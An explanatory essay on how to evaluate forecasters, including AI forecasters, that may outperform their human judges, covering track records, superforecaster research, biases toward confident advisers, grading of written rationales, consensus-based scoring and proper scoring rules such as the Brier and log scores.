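# How to measure superhuman forecasting when human judges cannot recognise a better forecast

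## Why a better forecast cannot be recognised when it is made

Superhuman forecasting means predicting events more accurately than the best human forecasters. It is hard to measure because the people who would normally check a forecaster's work may be worse at forecasting than the forecaster. For example, a judge, the person assessing the forecaster, might think an event is 70% likely while the forecaster says 90%, and the event then happens.

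Before the event happened, the judge knew only that the forecaster's 90% was 20 points above the judge's own 70%. The forecaster might have known more than the judge or might have been overconfident. The judge will tend to suspect overconfidence, because 70% is the judge's own best estimate, and a judge who thought 90% was more accurate would already have adopted it. A better forecast therefore looks like a mistake to the judge, and it looks worse the further it is from the judge's own.

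A single outcome is weak evidence about which forecast was better. Suppose the judge's estimate is 70%, the forecaster's is 90%, and the judge starts out giving each number an even chance of being right. Both expect the event, and it is only about 1.3 times as likely to happen if 90% is right (0.9 divided by 0.7). If it happens, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief on new evidence, raises the judge's probability that the forecaster's number is right from 50% to about 56%. If it doesn't happen, that probability falls to 25%, which is too high to rule the forecaster's number out. Nor can one success prove skill, because by that standard a forecaster who had said 99% would look better still.

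On the day before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the forecasters of Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by people with outstanding records, gave the Democrat in Ohio's Senate race an 85% chance of winning. Prices on the betting market Polymarket implied 74%. The Democrat won, but nobody can tell from that result whether 85% was the better forecast. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports that the company's forecasters beat the market on average over 16 races. That is better evidence than Ohio alone, but weaker than 16 independent tests would be. In Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Michigan, the company gave the Democrat a higher chance than the market did, and all four Democrats won, so the party's strong showing overall could explain much of the company's lead.

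Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, calls the judge's difficulty the novice/expert problem and traces it to Plato's *Charmides*, where Socrates asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Scientists evaluating a colleague can start from their own opinions about the subject, but novices have no opinions they trust enough to use that way. The judge in the opening case falls between the two, with an opinion that is good enough to be tempting to rely on but may be worse than the forecast being graded.

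Goldman compares the novice to a juror who did not see the crime. The juror cannot check the testimony against their own memory, but can find out whether the witness was there and has good eyesight. For a forecaster, the closest equivalent to an eyesight test is a track record of scores on forecasts made before their questions resolved.

David Dunning, known for the finding that people who lack a skill often cannot see that they lack it, argues that such "flawed evaluators" also tend to miss high competence in others. Most of the studies Dunning describes in a talk, published as *Why Do Fools Think They Are Wise?* (Dunning and Patton, 2026), concern people rating themselves, so they support this claim only indirectly. In one study, chess players, who have numerical ratings based on their results, tended to think that their ratings understated their true ability, by up to 180 points on average.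 Even a good record, which does not depend on anyone being convinced, will therefore not convince everyone.

### Questions that resolve

A track record needs forecasts that somebody can score. A forecast here is a probability that someone gives to an event before anyone knows the outcome. A judge can score it once the question resolves, meaning that the outcome is settled. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, give the example of whether Silvio Berlusconi would resign, lose an election or confidence vote, or otherwise leave office before 1 January 2012. The question names a person, covers the ways he could leave office and fixes a date, so forecasters who disagreed beforehand could still agree afterwards on what had happened.

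Expert commentary is seldom precise enough to score. "Might happen" can mean anything from 10% to 90%, as Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) point out in *Forecasting Tournaments*, and a commentator whose prediction fails can always reply that the event nearly happened or still will. Vague forecasts can also mislead the people who rely on them before the outcome is known. In 1961 the US joint chiefs of staff thought the planned Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba had roughly a 30% chance of success, but wrote that it had "a fair chance". The report's author meant "not too good", but President Kennedy allegedly took the phrase more favourably, according to Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*. After the invasion failed, a judge could have scored an estimate of 30%, but not "a fair chance".

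### One forecast and a long record

Many weather forecasters give the chance of rain in steps of ten percentage points. To check one, a judge takes all the days when the forecaster said 30% and counts how many were wet, then does the same for every other value. *Verification of internal risk measure estimates* (2014) cites the statistician Philip Dawid's example of a Chicago forecaster who made 2,820 such forecasts between 1972 and 1976. The frequencies matched the stated chances so well that nobody could doubt the forecaster was doing a good job. But this check cannot show whether the forecast for any particular day was good, because rain on a day with a 30% forecast only adds one to the count of wet days in that group.

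One difficulty is that a particular day happens only once. *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (2020) shows mathematically that when no case recurs exactly, and the forecaster always gives the same number for the same case, no test can confirm that the probabilities are right for each case, except to a uselessly loose standard. A tester can get further only by assuming something about the world, such as that similar cases have similar probabilities, or by having the forecaster randomise.

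There is also probably no single correct probability of rain for a given day. *On Individual Risk* (2014) imagines a forecaster with a crystal ball, who always says 0% or 100% and is never wrong. Over many days, the average of this forecaster's probabilities matches the share of days on which it rains. The same can be true of an ordinary meteorologist who said 30% on a day when the crystal ball said 100%, because the two differ in how much they know. Likewise, in the opening case, 70% may have been sensible given what the judge knew, and 90% given what the forecaster knew. Asking which was correct is therefore not very useful, but the judge can use a score to compare how close their forecasts come to the outcomes over many questions.

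In chess, too, the overall result is easier to judge than a single decision. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) notes that people can easily check whether a chess program won but cannot grade its individual moves, since such programs have long outplayed every human. A single forecast is like a move, and a long run of resolved questions is like a game. A judge needs no special insight to score that run, only the outcomes and some arithmetic.

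Skill is harder to measure in forecasting than in chess. A chess game has a winner within hours, and luck plays little part in it. A single resolved question is weaker evidence of skill, because the better forecast often gets the worse score. If 90% was the right probability in the opening case, the event would still fail to happen one time in ten, and the judge's 70% would then get the better score.

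### How the Good Judgment Project found superforecasters

The best-known human track records come from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's work. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) recounts that in the 1980s Tetlock noticed that eminent analysts of the cold war disagreed about how it was going and what would come next, and began to collect predictions that could later be checked. The resulting 2005 book drew on about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts. Harford writes that the specialists barely beat dart-throwing chimps. Tetlock and colleagues caution that the study had no public winners or losers and that its design gave the experts little reason to do their best.

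A real contest followed in 2011, when the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, had five university-based groups compete at forecasting world events. Tetlock and Mellers's group, the Good Judgment Project, won. It began its first year with 2,246 participants. For the second year, the researchers put the 60 top performers, roughly the top 2%, into five teams of 12 and called them superforecasters.

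The project chose the top 2% of its forecasters at the end of each year, and over four years and more than 500 questions Mellers and colleagues found that these superforecasters stayed accurate. Some of the experts whom the project consulted had predicted that the first ones chosen would soon sink back towards the average, because anyone who picks the top of a large group by one year's results will pick some lucky people. Mellers and colleagues scored every forecast from 0 (perfect) to 2 (as wrong as possible). In the second year, the superforecasters averaged 0.25 in the first week of a question, while the other groups averaged between 0.38 and 0.46. In the last week, with more news to go on, the superforecasters averaged 0.07 and the other groups between 0.16 and 0.26.

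This is a slightly unclear test of individual talent, because the superforecasters had moved into elite teams at the same time. The project's own experiments showed that teamwork improves forecasts, so a gain from the new teams could have hidden some decline in individual performance. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* describes them as "partly discovered and partly created". The method still worked well as a way round the judge's difficulty, because the researchers chose people on one set of outcomes and tested them on another, and nobody had to find a particular forecast convincing.

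### What "superhuman" claims

A forecaster is superhuman if its expected score beats the best human standard on a stated class of questions. The expected score is an average over all the ways events could have gone, so a lucky streak can improve a forecaster's actual score but not its expected score.

The class of questions matters because skill at forecasting one class may not transfer to another. The writer Scott Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, gives progress in AI as an example. By Alexander's account, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year, and in the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of prize problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. Some experts doubt that AI is a special case. Still, an excellent record on elections and interest rates is not much evidence of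 skill at forecasting AI, or anything else the record leaves out.

The human standard that a superhuman forecaster has to beat could be an individual's forecast, the median of a group, the forecast of a team that talks and updates, or a market price. Combining many people's forecasts cancels some of their errors, so a median is usually more accurate than one person. For this reason, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* complained that comparing a single AI model with the median of a crowd of superforecasters seemed unfair to the model. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes the opposite complaint about the same benchmark, ForecastBench, arguing that the superforecasters were too easy to match because they worked largely alone and hardly updated. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the matter, but randomised experiments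 support its view that teams forecast better. The two complaints are compatible, since the median of people working alone is harder to beat than one of those people and probably easier to beat than a good team. The choice of standard can also change the conclusion. In the summer 2026 round of a tournament run by the forecasting site Metaculus, a team of professionals and a team of bots finished almost level, while humans took the top four places on the individual leaderboard (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

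Nobody knows how far a forecaster could surpass the best of these standards. Some events cannot be foreseen, and *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) notes that the limit of real-world predictability is unknown. On ForecastBench's scale, giving every event a 50% chance scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. Harford gives the typical superforecaster's score as 68.9. If the highest score achievable in practice were 90, a superhuman forecaster could stand out clearly. If it were 71, the best possible forecaster would score only slightly higher than a good human one, and a judge would need a great many questions to tell them apart.

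This became a practical problem in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. In Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a few top superforecasters said they were no longer confident of beating the AI systems. A judge who doubts a forecast from such a system may have no clearly better human forecaster to ask.

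### Outcomes that come soon, late or never

A judge's options depend on when the outcomes arrive. Questions in the first two years of the Good Judgment Project stayed open for 102 days on average, and the longest for 418. When outcomes arrive this soon, the judge can wait and score the forecasts against them. The judge's work is then to choose the scoring rule, the questions and the human standard, and to collect enough questions for luck to average out.

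Other outcomes come too late to be useful. One of Harford's examples is whether Vladimir Putin will be president of Russia at the end of 2030. Someone who needs the forecast in 2026 has to decide whether to trust it four years before the question resolves, and by 2030 the makers of an AI forecaster will probably have replaced it several times. The judge has to rely on indirect evidence: the forecaster's record on questions that resolve sooner, its results on past questions whose answers it has not seen, and whether its forecasts contradict one another.

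Some forecasts can never be checked against an outcome. Fluri and colleagues give the example of a prediction that a suspect will commit another crime. If the suspect goes to jail, nobody will find out what they would have done if free. Conditional forecasts can have the same problem. A forecast of what the stock market will do if the Democrats win the next election cannot be checked if they lose. Even if they win, Alexander explains, nobody can tell from the market's performance what their victory caused, since a bad economy might both put them in office and continue afterwards. A judge can still look for contradictions in such forecasts, or test the forecaster on similar questions whose outcomes become known, but a forecaster could pass both checks and be wrong about the effect of the election.

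## What people reward when they grade forecasts by reading them

A judge who does not want to wait for outcomes could grade the reasoning behind each forecast instead. This would work if the qualities that impress readers were correlated with accuracy. Psychologists have tested whether they are, by varying how confident an adviser sounds and by comparing the written reasoning of good and bad forecasters.

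### Confident advisers

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, ran three experiments in which college students compared two fictional financial advisers who gave probabilities that various stocks would rise. One adviser's probabilities roughly matched how often the stocks rose, while the other's were too extreme. Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001) reports that the advisers judged 24 stocks and were right about the same number, yet two thirds of the students would rather hire the overconfident one. In the third experiment, an adviser's confidence also affected how many correct calls the students thought he or she had made.

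Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, examined what changes when people can see whether an adviser was right. In their second study, 377 people, mostly students, estimated strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs. Each person made a first guess, received an estimate from a fictional adviser and could then revise the guess. Advisers were either about 95% or about 30% confident, and either right about all five photographs or wrong about all five. The experimenters varied confidence and accuracy independently, so an adviser's confidence did not predict their accuracy.

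One group learned after each photograph how close the adviser's estimate had been. They moved 82% of the way towards an accurate adviser's estimate and 53% of the way towards an inaccurate one's, and the adviser's confidence made no clear difference. Another group, which got no feedback on accuracy, rated the accurate and inaccurate advisers as equally accurate and followed the confident ones. They moved 93% of the way towards a confident adviser's estimate and 60% of the way towards an unconfident one's. A judge who grades forecasts before the outcomes are known is in the same position as this group.

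The remaining participants could buy feedback on each photograph for one lottery ticket towards a cash prize. Only 44% ever did, including 35% of those with a confident adviser and 53% of those whose adviser was not confident. Confident advisers were both more persuasive and less likely to be checked. People used information about accuracy sensibly when they got it for free, but an adviser who is right all five times or wrong all five times is much easier to assess than a forecaster.

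Following confident people is generally reasonable, because confidence and accuracy often go together outside the laboratory, though sometimes weakly. There is a further reason to do so with probabilities, since a forecaster who knows more can honestly give numbers closer to 0% and 100%, as the forecaster with the crystal ball does, but a forecaster who knows nothing extra can give the same numbers.

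Readers do not always prefer certainty. Across 11 studies with 4,806 participants, *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* found that people thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but did not mind advice given as a range or a numerical probability. When choosing between two advisers, they were more likely to pick the one who gave uncertain advice. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) compared estimates with and without a confidence interval, a range that probably contains the true value. In all but one of the studies they describe, people were more inclined to choose the adviser's forecast over their own when it came with an interval, though the difference was not always statistically significant. These results suggest that readers are unlikely to mark a forecaster down merely for giving a probability such as 70%.

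The preference for high confidence reverses for some readers. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, gave people the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. People who did badly took high confidence as a sign of expertise, while those who did well tended to take it as a sign of incompetence unless the situation suggested that certainty was reasonable. Choosing more reflective readers would therefore replace one bias with another, and they might mark down a forecaster who is rightly certain. Advisers also seemed more expert when their confidence varied from one prediction to the next. This is a more sensible clue, since a good forecaster is surer of some events than of others, but a bad forecaster can vary its numbers too.

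### Readers who already have an opinion

A judge usually has a view of their own, unlike the students in the stock experiments, who had none about the fictional companies. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, found that people who formed an opinion and then received advice tended to give their own opinion more weight than the advice. The people guessing weights moved further towards the advice, probably because they believed that their advisers had seen full-body photographs. A forecaster's written reasons seldom come with such clear evidence of better information.

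More argument does not necessarily resolve disagreements between forecasters. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and domain experts estimated the risks to humanity from nuclear war, pandemics, AI and other causes. The participants exchanged arguments for months, with incentives to persuade one another, but their estimates hardly converged. They disagreed most about AI. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among domain experts.

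The two groups' estimates still differed by a factor of about eight after months of sharing what they knew. We don't yet know which group was closer. But unless the two estimates were equally inaccurate, one group of able and motivated people read the case for a better estimate and kept their own.

### What written reasoning reveals about accuracy

Readers might do better if they knew which features to look for. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, used software to score the short rationales that people wrote in forecasting tournaments sponsored by US intelligence. One feature they scored was the use of comparison classes, which are sets of similar past cases that show how often something happens. Asked whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer-range missile in the summer of 2019, one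 forecaster speculated about Kim Jong Un's need for attention, while another noted that the last such launch was in 2017. Better forecasters tended to reason more like the second. They also did more to weigh opposing considerations, which psychologists call dialectical complexity.

These relationships were real but modest. In a tournament with 485 forecasters, accuracy had a correlation of 0.18 with the use of comparison classes, 0.20 with dialectical complexity and 0.12 with the length of the rationale, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In data from the Good Judgment Project, the correlations for comparison classes and dialectical complexity were higher, at 0.32 and 0.28. Even a correlation of 0.32 means that the feature is associated with only about a tenth of the variation in accuracy, since that share is the square of the correlation.

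The researchers also tested whether software could use such features to identify which group a rationale came from. Given one rationale from a superforecaster team and one from an ordinary team with the same training, it would pick out the superforecasters' rationale about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The 64% overstates the software's accuracy, because the researchers tested it on the same rationales they had used to fit it.

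Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020), in *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, used software that learned which features of a text indicate skill from 55,099 forecasts on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. Given everything a person had written, the software could tell the 500 best forecasters from the 500 worst about 70% of the time. Given only each person's first justification, 70% of the 50 people it ranked highest were in the better half of forecasters. Ranking people by the score of that first forecast, once its question had resolved, gave 64%. The text was therefore about as informative as one outcome, which is not much, but it can be read months before the question resolves.

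Telling good forecasters from bad ones is a different task from grading their forecasts. Zong and colleagues also studied financial analysts' predictions of company earnings, comparing each analyst's more accurate predictions with the same analyst's less accurate ones. Software told the two apart correctly between about 60% and 70% of the time. In the analysts' notes, the accurate predictions contained less hedging than the inaccurate ones, although the best forecasters on Good Judgment Open hedged more than the worst. Both findings could be true if skilled people hedge more overall but hedge least when they are right. In that case, a reader who rewarded hedging would pick good forecasters but favour their less accurate forecasts.

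All of this evidence comes from comparing better human forecasters with worse ones. It cannot show whether a forecaster more accurate than any human would write like a superforecaster, or whether readers would find its reasons strange.

Human readers also misjudge which arguments are useful. *Assessing Objective Recommendation Quality through Political Forecasting* (Schwartz et al., 2017) compared forecasters' ratings of one another's comments with how much the comments improved people's forecasts. Raters favoured comments about business dealings and material things, but these were no more helpful than others. The helpful comments tended to have more complex sentences, joined by words such as "though" and "whereas".

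Any grading scheme also changes what people write. In the fourth year of the Good Judgment Project, the researchers told some forecasters that they would grade them on how well their rationales followed the project's guidelines, and not on accuracy. Karvetski and colleagues give the results for forecasters who had received training and wrote enough to analyse:

| Group | Average words per rationale | Accuracy (standard deviations above the mean) |
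|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 46 | 0.01 |
| Working alone, graded on reasoning | 62 | 0.00 |
| In teams | 54 | 0.21 |
| In teams, graded on reasoning | 73 | 0.18 |

The forecasters whom the project graded on reasoning wrote about a third more and were no more accurate. In a statistical model covering all four years, this kind of grading did improve accuracy slightly, but by less than half as much as training. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, studied more than a thousand forecasters over ten months and found long-term benefits from holding people responsible for outcomes. The risk of rewarding longer explanations without improving accuracy is probably greater with an AI forecaster, because a language model can supply any number of comparison classes and opposing considerations, whether or not they influenced its forecast.

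Readers may also go by the writer's reputation. Among the experts whose predictions Tetlock collected, those in most demand from the media were more overconfident than their less famous colleagues, possibly because producers and editors, like the students choosing a financial adviser, mistake confidence for knowledge. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) reviews more than 40 ways of identifying good forecasters and sorts them into five categories, roughly in order of how well they work. Scores based on outcomes come first. Expertise, which includes education, publications and media appearances as well as tests of knowledge, comes last. Analysis of rationales falls in the middle category, with other behaviour such as how often people update their forecasts.

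### Grading by closeness to the human consensus

A judge who does not trust any single reader might compare each forecast with the combined forecast of many people. This is easy, but a forecast gets full marks only by agreeing with the crowd, so the method cannot reward a forecast for being more accurate than the crowd's.

The penalty for being better than the crowd is easy to work out. Suppose the consensus is 70%, and 90% is the right probability given what the forecaster knows. Count the event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not, and score each forecast by its squared difference from that outcome, so that lower is better. The expected scores are then:

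- for the consensus, 0.9 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.1 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.13
- for the forecaster, 0.9 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.1 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.09

The forecaster leads the crowd by 0.04. Suppose the judge instead scores forecasts by their squared distance from the consensus. The forecaster then gets (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04, while anyone who copies the crowd gets a perfect 0. In general, if *p* is the right probability and *c* is the consensus, the forecaster's expected lead over the crowd is (*p* − *c*)², which is also its penalty for disagreeing, so its grade gets worse as it improves on the consensus.

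Closeness to the consensus can still help identify the better forecasters in an ordinary crowd, so some scoring methods use other people's forecasts in place of outcomes. Atanasov and Himmelstein rank such measures second, just below those based on outcomes. These measures work when people's errors are unrelated to the crowd's, because the crowd's error then adds the same amount, on average, to everyone's score and leaves the order unchanged. The order can change when some forecasters share the crowd's mistakes, because sharing them improves their scores. An AI system tuned to agree with people is likely to share those mistakes.

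Metaculus used an automated search to improve the prompt, or written instructions, for GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model. The search favoured prompts that produced forecasts close to the site's community prediction, which combines its users' forecasts. The resulting prompt beat the original on that measure, but did worse in a live tournament in autumn 2025, where outcomes determined the scores. Over roughly 350 questions, the tuned prompt averaged 2.76 points per question and the original averaged 4.71.

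GPT-4.1 was unlikely to be a better forecaster than the Metaculus community, so the penalty for being better than the crowd is probably not the main explanation. Metaculus suggests several others, including out-of-date community predictions and differences between the tuning questions and the tournament questions, but it has tested none of them. The result comes from one model and one tournament, but it shows that a forecaster can move closer to the consensus without becoming more accurate, even when the consensus is probably the better forecast.

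### Errors that a reader can catch

Readers are much better at spotting certain bad forecasts than at ranking good ones. Another forecaster who answered the question about North Korean missiles argued that the country would probably test again because it had launched a short-range missile and some rockets in May. The question was about missiles of medium range or longer, so a reader who knows nothing else about North Korea can see that this evidence does not match the question.

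AI forecasters make similar mistakes. People who build bots for Metaculus tournaments report that a bot will sometimes mistake an open question for a resolved one and submit a forecast close to 0% or 100%. One builder lost 80 points on a single question because of a unit error. In a Metaculus survey about the autumn 2025 tournament, two thirds of the prize winners said they reviewed their bots' work by hand, and several builders had caught mix-ups over units or dates this way. Readers can also easily spot out-of-date news when a rationale describes talks that have since collapsed or a candidate who has withdrawn.

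A reader can find such errors without being the better forecaster, by checking the wording of the question, a calendar or a news report. The reader can also spot forecasts that contradict one another. But removing the forecasts with errors doesn't rank the rest. Two forecasters can understand a question correctly, cite the same accurate facts and still say 70% and 90%, because they weigh the facts differently. A judge who grades by reading should therefore have to name a specific error before marking a forecast down. Other people can check whether a forecaster missed yesterday's ceasefire, but if the judge objects only that 90% seems too high, they learn only that the judge's own estimate is lower.

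## Choosing a score: calibration, the Brier score and the log score

A judge who scores forecasts against outcomes needs a formula that turns each forecast and its outcome into a number, and a bad formula can give the worse forecaster the better score. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, warned that weather forecasters may state something other than what they believe in order to score well. Working out which forecast will score well is often easier than working out the weather.

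Suppose a judge scores each forecast by its absolute distance from the outcome, so that a forecast of 70% gets a penalty of 0.3 if the event happens and 0.7 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the probability is 70% and says so expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. Saying 100% instead lowers the expected penalty to 0.3, so this rule encourages forecasters to exaggerate.

A score is proper if forecasters can never expect to do better than by reporting what they believe. It is strictly proper if any other report has a worse expected score (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*). Accuracy, the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%, is proper but not strictly proper, because a forecaster who believes an event is 90% likely would get the same score for reporting 51% or 99%.

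Seismologists have used an improper score. The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability, which tests earthquake forecasts, ranked some models with a gambling score, in which forecasters win when they give the actual outcome a higher probability than their rivals do on average. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) proves that with three or more forecasters, the correct forecast can have a lower expected score than a wrong one. Suppose an area has a 0.1% chance of an earthquake, and three forecasters say 0%, 0.1% and 0.3%. By the paper's formula, the 0% forecast has the best expected score, because it is furthest below the average, which the 0.3% forecast has pulled above the true chance.

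### The Brier score and the log score

The two most common scores for yes-or-no questions are both strictly proper. If *q* is the forecast probability:

- The Brier score is (1 − *q*)² if the event happens and *q*² if it does not, averaged over questions. Lower is better. Perfect foresight gets 0, and always saying 50% gets 0.25.
- The log score is ln *q* if the event happens and ln(1 − *q*) if it does not, averaged over questions, where ln is the natural logarithm. Higher is better. Perfect foresight gets 0, and always saying 50% gets −0.69.

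Published scores may not be directly comparable, because authors use different scales and signs. Brier's original formula adds up the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles every score, and the Good Judgment Project also used this scale from 0 to 2. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that authors differ on whether a higher or lower score is better.

In the opening case, where the event happened, the judge's 70% gets a Brier score of 0.09 and the forecaster's 90% gets 0.01. If the event had not happened, they would have scored 0.49 and 0.81.

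It takes only a few lines to prove that the Brier score is proper. Suppose the event has probability *p* and the forecaster says *q*. With probability *p* the score is (1 − *q*)², and with probability 1 − *p* it is *q*². The expected score is therefore

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p* − 2*pq* + *q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The forecaster has no control over the first term, *p*(1 − *p*). The second term is the squared distance between the forecast and the right probability, and it is zero only if *q* = *p*. Forecasters who don't know *p* can substitute their own belief, and the same algebra shows that they expect the best score from reporting it.

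The judge can use this result without knowing *p*. If two forecasters answer the same question with *q*₁ and *q*₂, both expected scores include *p*(1 − *p*), which cancels when the judge subtracts one from the other. This leaves (*q*₁ − *p*)² − (*q*₂ − *p*)², so whoever is closer to *p* has the better expected score. In the opening case, the forecaster's 90% has a better expected score than the judge's 70% if *p* is above 80%, and a worse one if *p* is below 80%. Over many questions, the average difference in actual scores, which the judge can calculate from the forecasts and outcomes, approaches the average difference in expected scores. How many questions this takes depends on sampling error, which a later section covers.

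Since the right probability depends on what one knows, *p* needs a definition. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the best forecast anyone could make from all the information available on the date of the forecast. A forecaster can fall short of this by failing to find relevant information, or by giving the wrong probability for the information it has found. These two shortfalls add up to the whole expected gap between its score and the ideal score. Ye and colleagues trained a language model to search for news and make forecasts, rewarding it for good Brier scores and for correctly formatted answers. On one set of test questions, many with more than two possible answers, its Brier score improved from 0.731 to 0.626 on the doubled scale. The model got better both at finding evidence and at turning evidence into probabilities, although its training never included the right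 probability for any question.

The log score is also strictly proper. Setting the derivative to zero shows that its expected value, *p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*), is highest when *q* = *p*. The expected lead of a forecaster who says *p* over one who says *q* is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, *p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)). This lead depends on the ratios between the forecasts, while the Brier lead depends on their difference.

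*Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) points out that if the events are independent, a forecaster's total log score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to everything that happened. The difference between two forecasters' totals measures how strongly the outcomes favour one set of forecasts over the other. When the event in the opening case happened, the forecaster gained a lead of ln(0.9/0.7), or 0.25, which corresponds to the factor of 1.3 in the first section. A total lead of 3 would mean that the outcomes were about 20 times as likely under the forecaster's numbers as under the judge's. That figure would overstate the evidence if the questions were related, as the Senate races probably were.

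### Why calibration is not enough

Forecasters with very different abilities can all be perfectly calibrated, meaning, for example, that events they give a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. Calibration is still reasonable to want, and many people would check it first.

Suppose that it rains on 90 of 300 days, a base rate of 30%, and that three forecasters give a chance of rain for each day:

- C says 30% every day.
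- D says 70% on 100 days, of which 70 are wet, and 10% on the other 200, of which 20 are wet.
- E splits D's 70% days evenly into 90% and 50%, and D's 10% days evenly into 20% and 0%. Rain falls on 45 of the 50 days given 90%, 25 of the 50 given 50%, 20 of the 100 given 20% and none of the 100 given 0%.

All three are perfectly calibrated, but E is the most useful for choosing a picnic day and C is no use at all. Their Brier scores of 0.21, 0.13 and 0.11 rank them correctly.

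In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how the Brier score combines calibration with the ability to tell wet days from dry ones. Take all the days on which a forecaster gave the same probability *q*, let *f* be the share of them that were wet, and let *b* be the base rate over all days. Then:

Brier score = average of (*q* − *f*)² − average of (*f* − *b*)² + *b*(1 − *b*)

The first term is the calibration error, which is zero for C, D and E. The second is discrimination, which meteorologists call resolution. It measures how far the forecaster's groups of days differ from the average day. Discrimination improves the score, so the formula subtracts it. The last term is uncertainty, which depends only on the weather and is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for everyone. C, who doesn't separate the days at all, scores exactly 0.21. In Brier's own similar example, it had rained on three of ten occasions.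 Saying 30% every time would have scored 0.42 on the doubled scale, while the forecasts actually made scored 0.19.

A fourth forecaster, F, picks out the same 100 days as D but says 90% on them instead of 70%.

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.210 | −0.61 |
| D | 0 | 0.080 | 0.130 | −0.42 |
| E | 0 | 0.100 | 0.110 | −0.34 |
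| F | 0.013 | 0.080 | 0.143 | −0.47 |

F is overconfident but still much better than C, and a judge who looked only at calibration would choose C. F's fault is also easy to correct. A judge who notices that F's 90% days are wet 70% of the time can read 90% as 70% and get D's forecasts. Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* shows that the calibration error is exactly the improvement from this kind of correction, here 0.143 − 0.130. No correction can turn C into D, because C's forecasts contain no information about how the days differ. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) therefore treat the ability to sort cases into groups as the sign of expertise and argue that a judge should test experts by their Brier scores. They add that a forecaster can always make the calibration error as small as they like, using strategies that the next section explains.

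Calibration can even count against the better forecaster. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes two forecasters predicting which of 100 cardinals will become pope. The first gives each cardinal a 1% chance and is perfectly calibrated. The second gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to everyone else. One of the five front-runners, or 20%, is elected, so the second forecaster looks badly calibrated. This would have been true whatever happened, because only one cardinal can win and the share of front-runners elected must therefore be 0% or 20%. Yet the second forecaster has the better Brier score, at 0.0085 against 0.0099, and the better log score, at −0.032 against −0.056.

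Murphy's decomposition works best for repeated forecasts of the same kind of event. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (Merkle and Hartman, 2018) explains that it does not transfer easily to tournaments with questions on many subjects. One reason is that the base rate depends on how the organisers word the questions. If they ask whether a president will stay in office instead of whether the president will leave, a likely "no" becomes a likely "yes". Rewording some questions this way leaves everyone's Brier score unchanged, but it can change the uncertainty and discrimination terms.

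Precise forecasts cause another problem. If a forecaster never gives the same probability twice, each group contains one event, which either happened or did not. The formula then gives the highest possible discrimination, however little the forecaster knows. Testers usually avoid this by grouping forecasts into ranges, such as 60% to 70%, but the terms then depend on the ranges they choose and may not add up exactly to the Brier score. It is safer to rank forecasters by the total score and use the decomposition to find out why one of them did badly.

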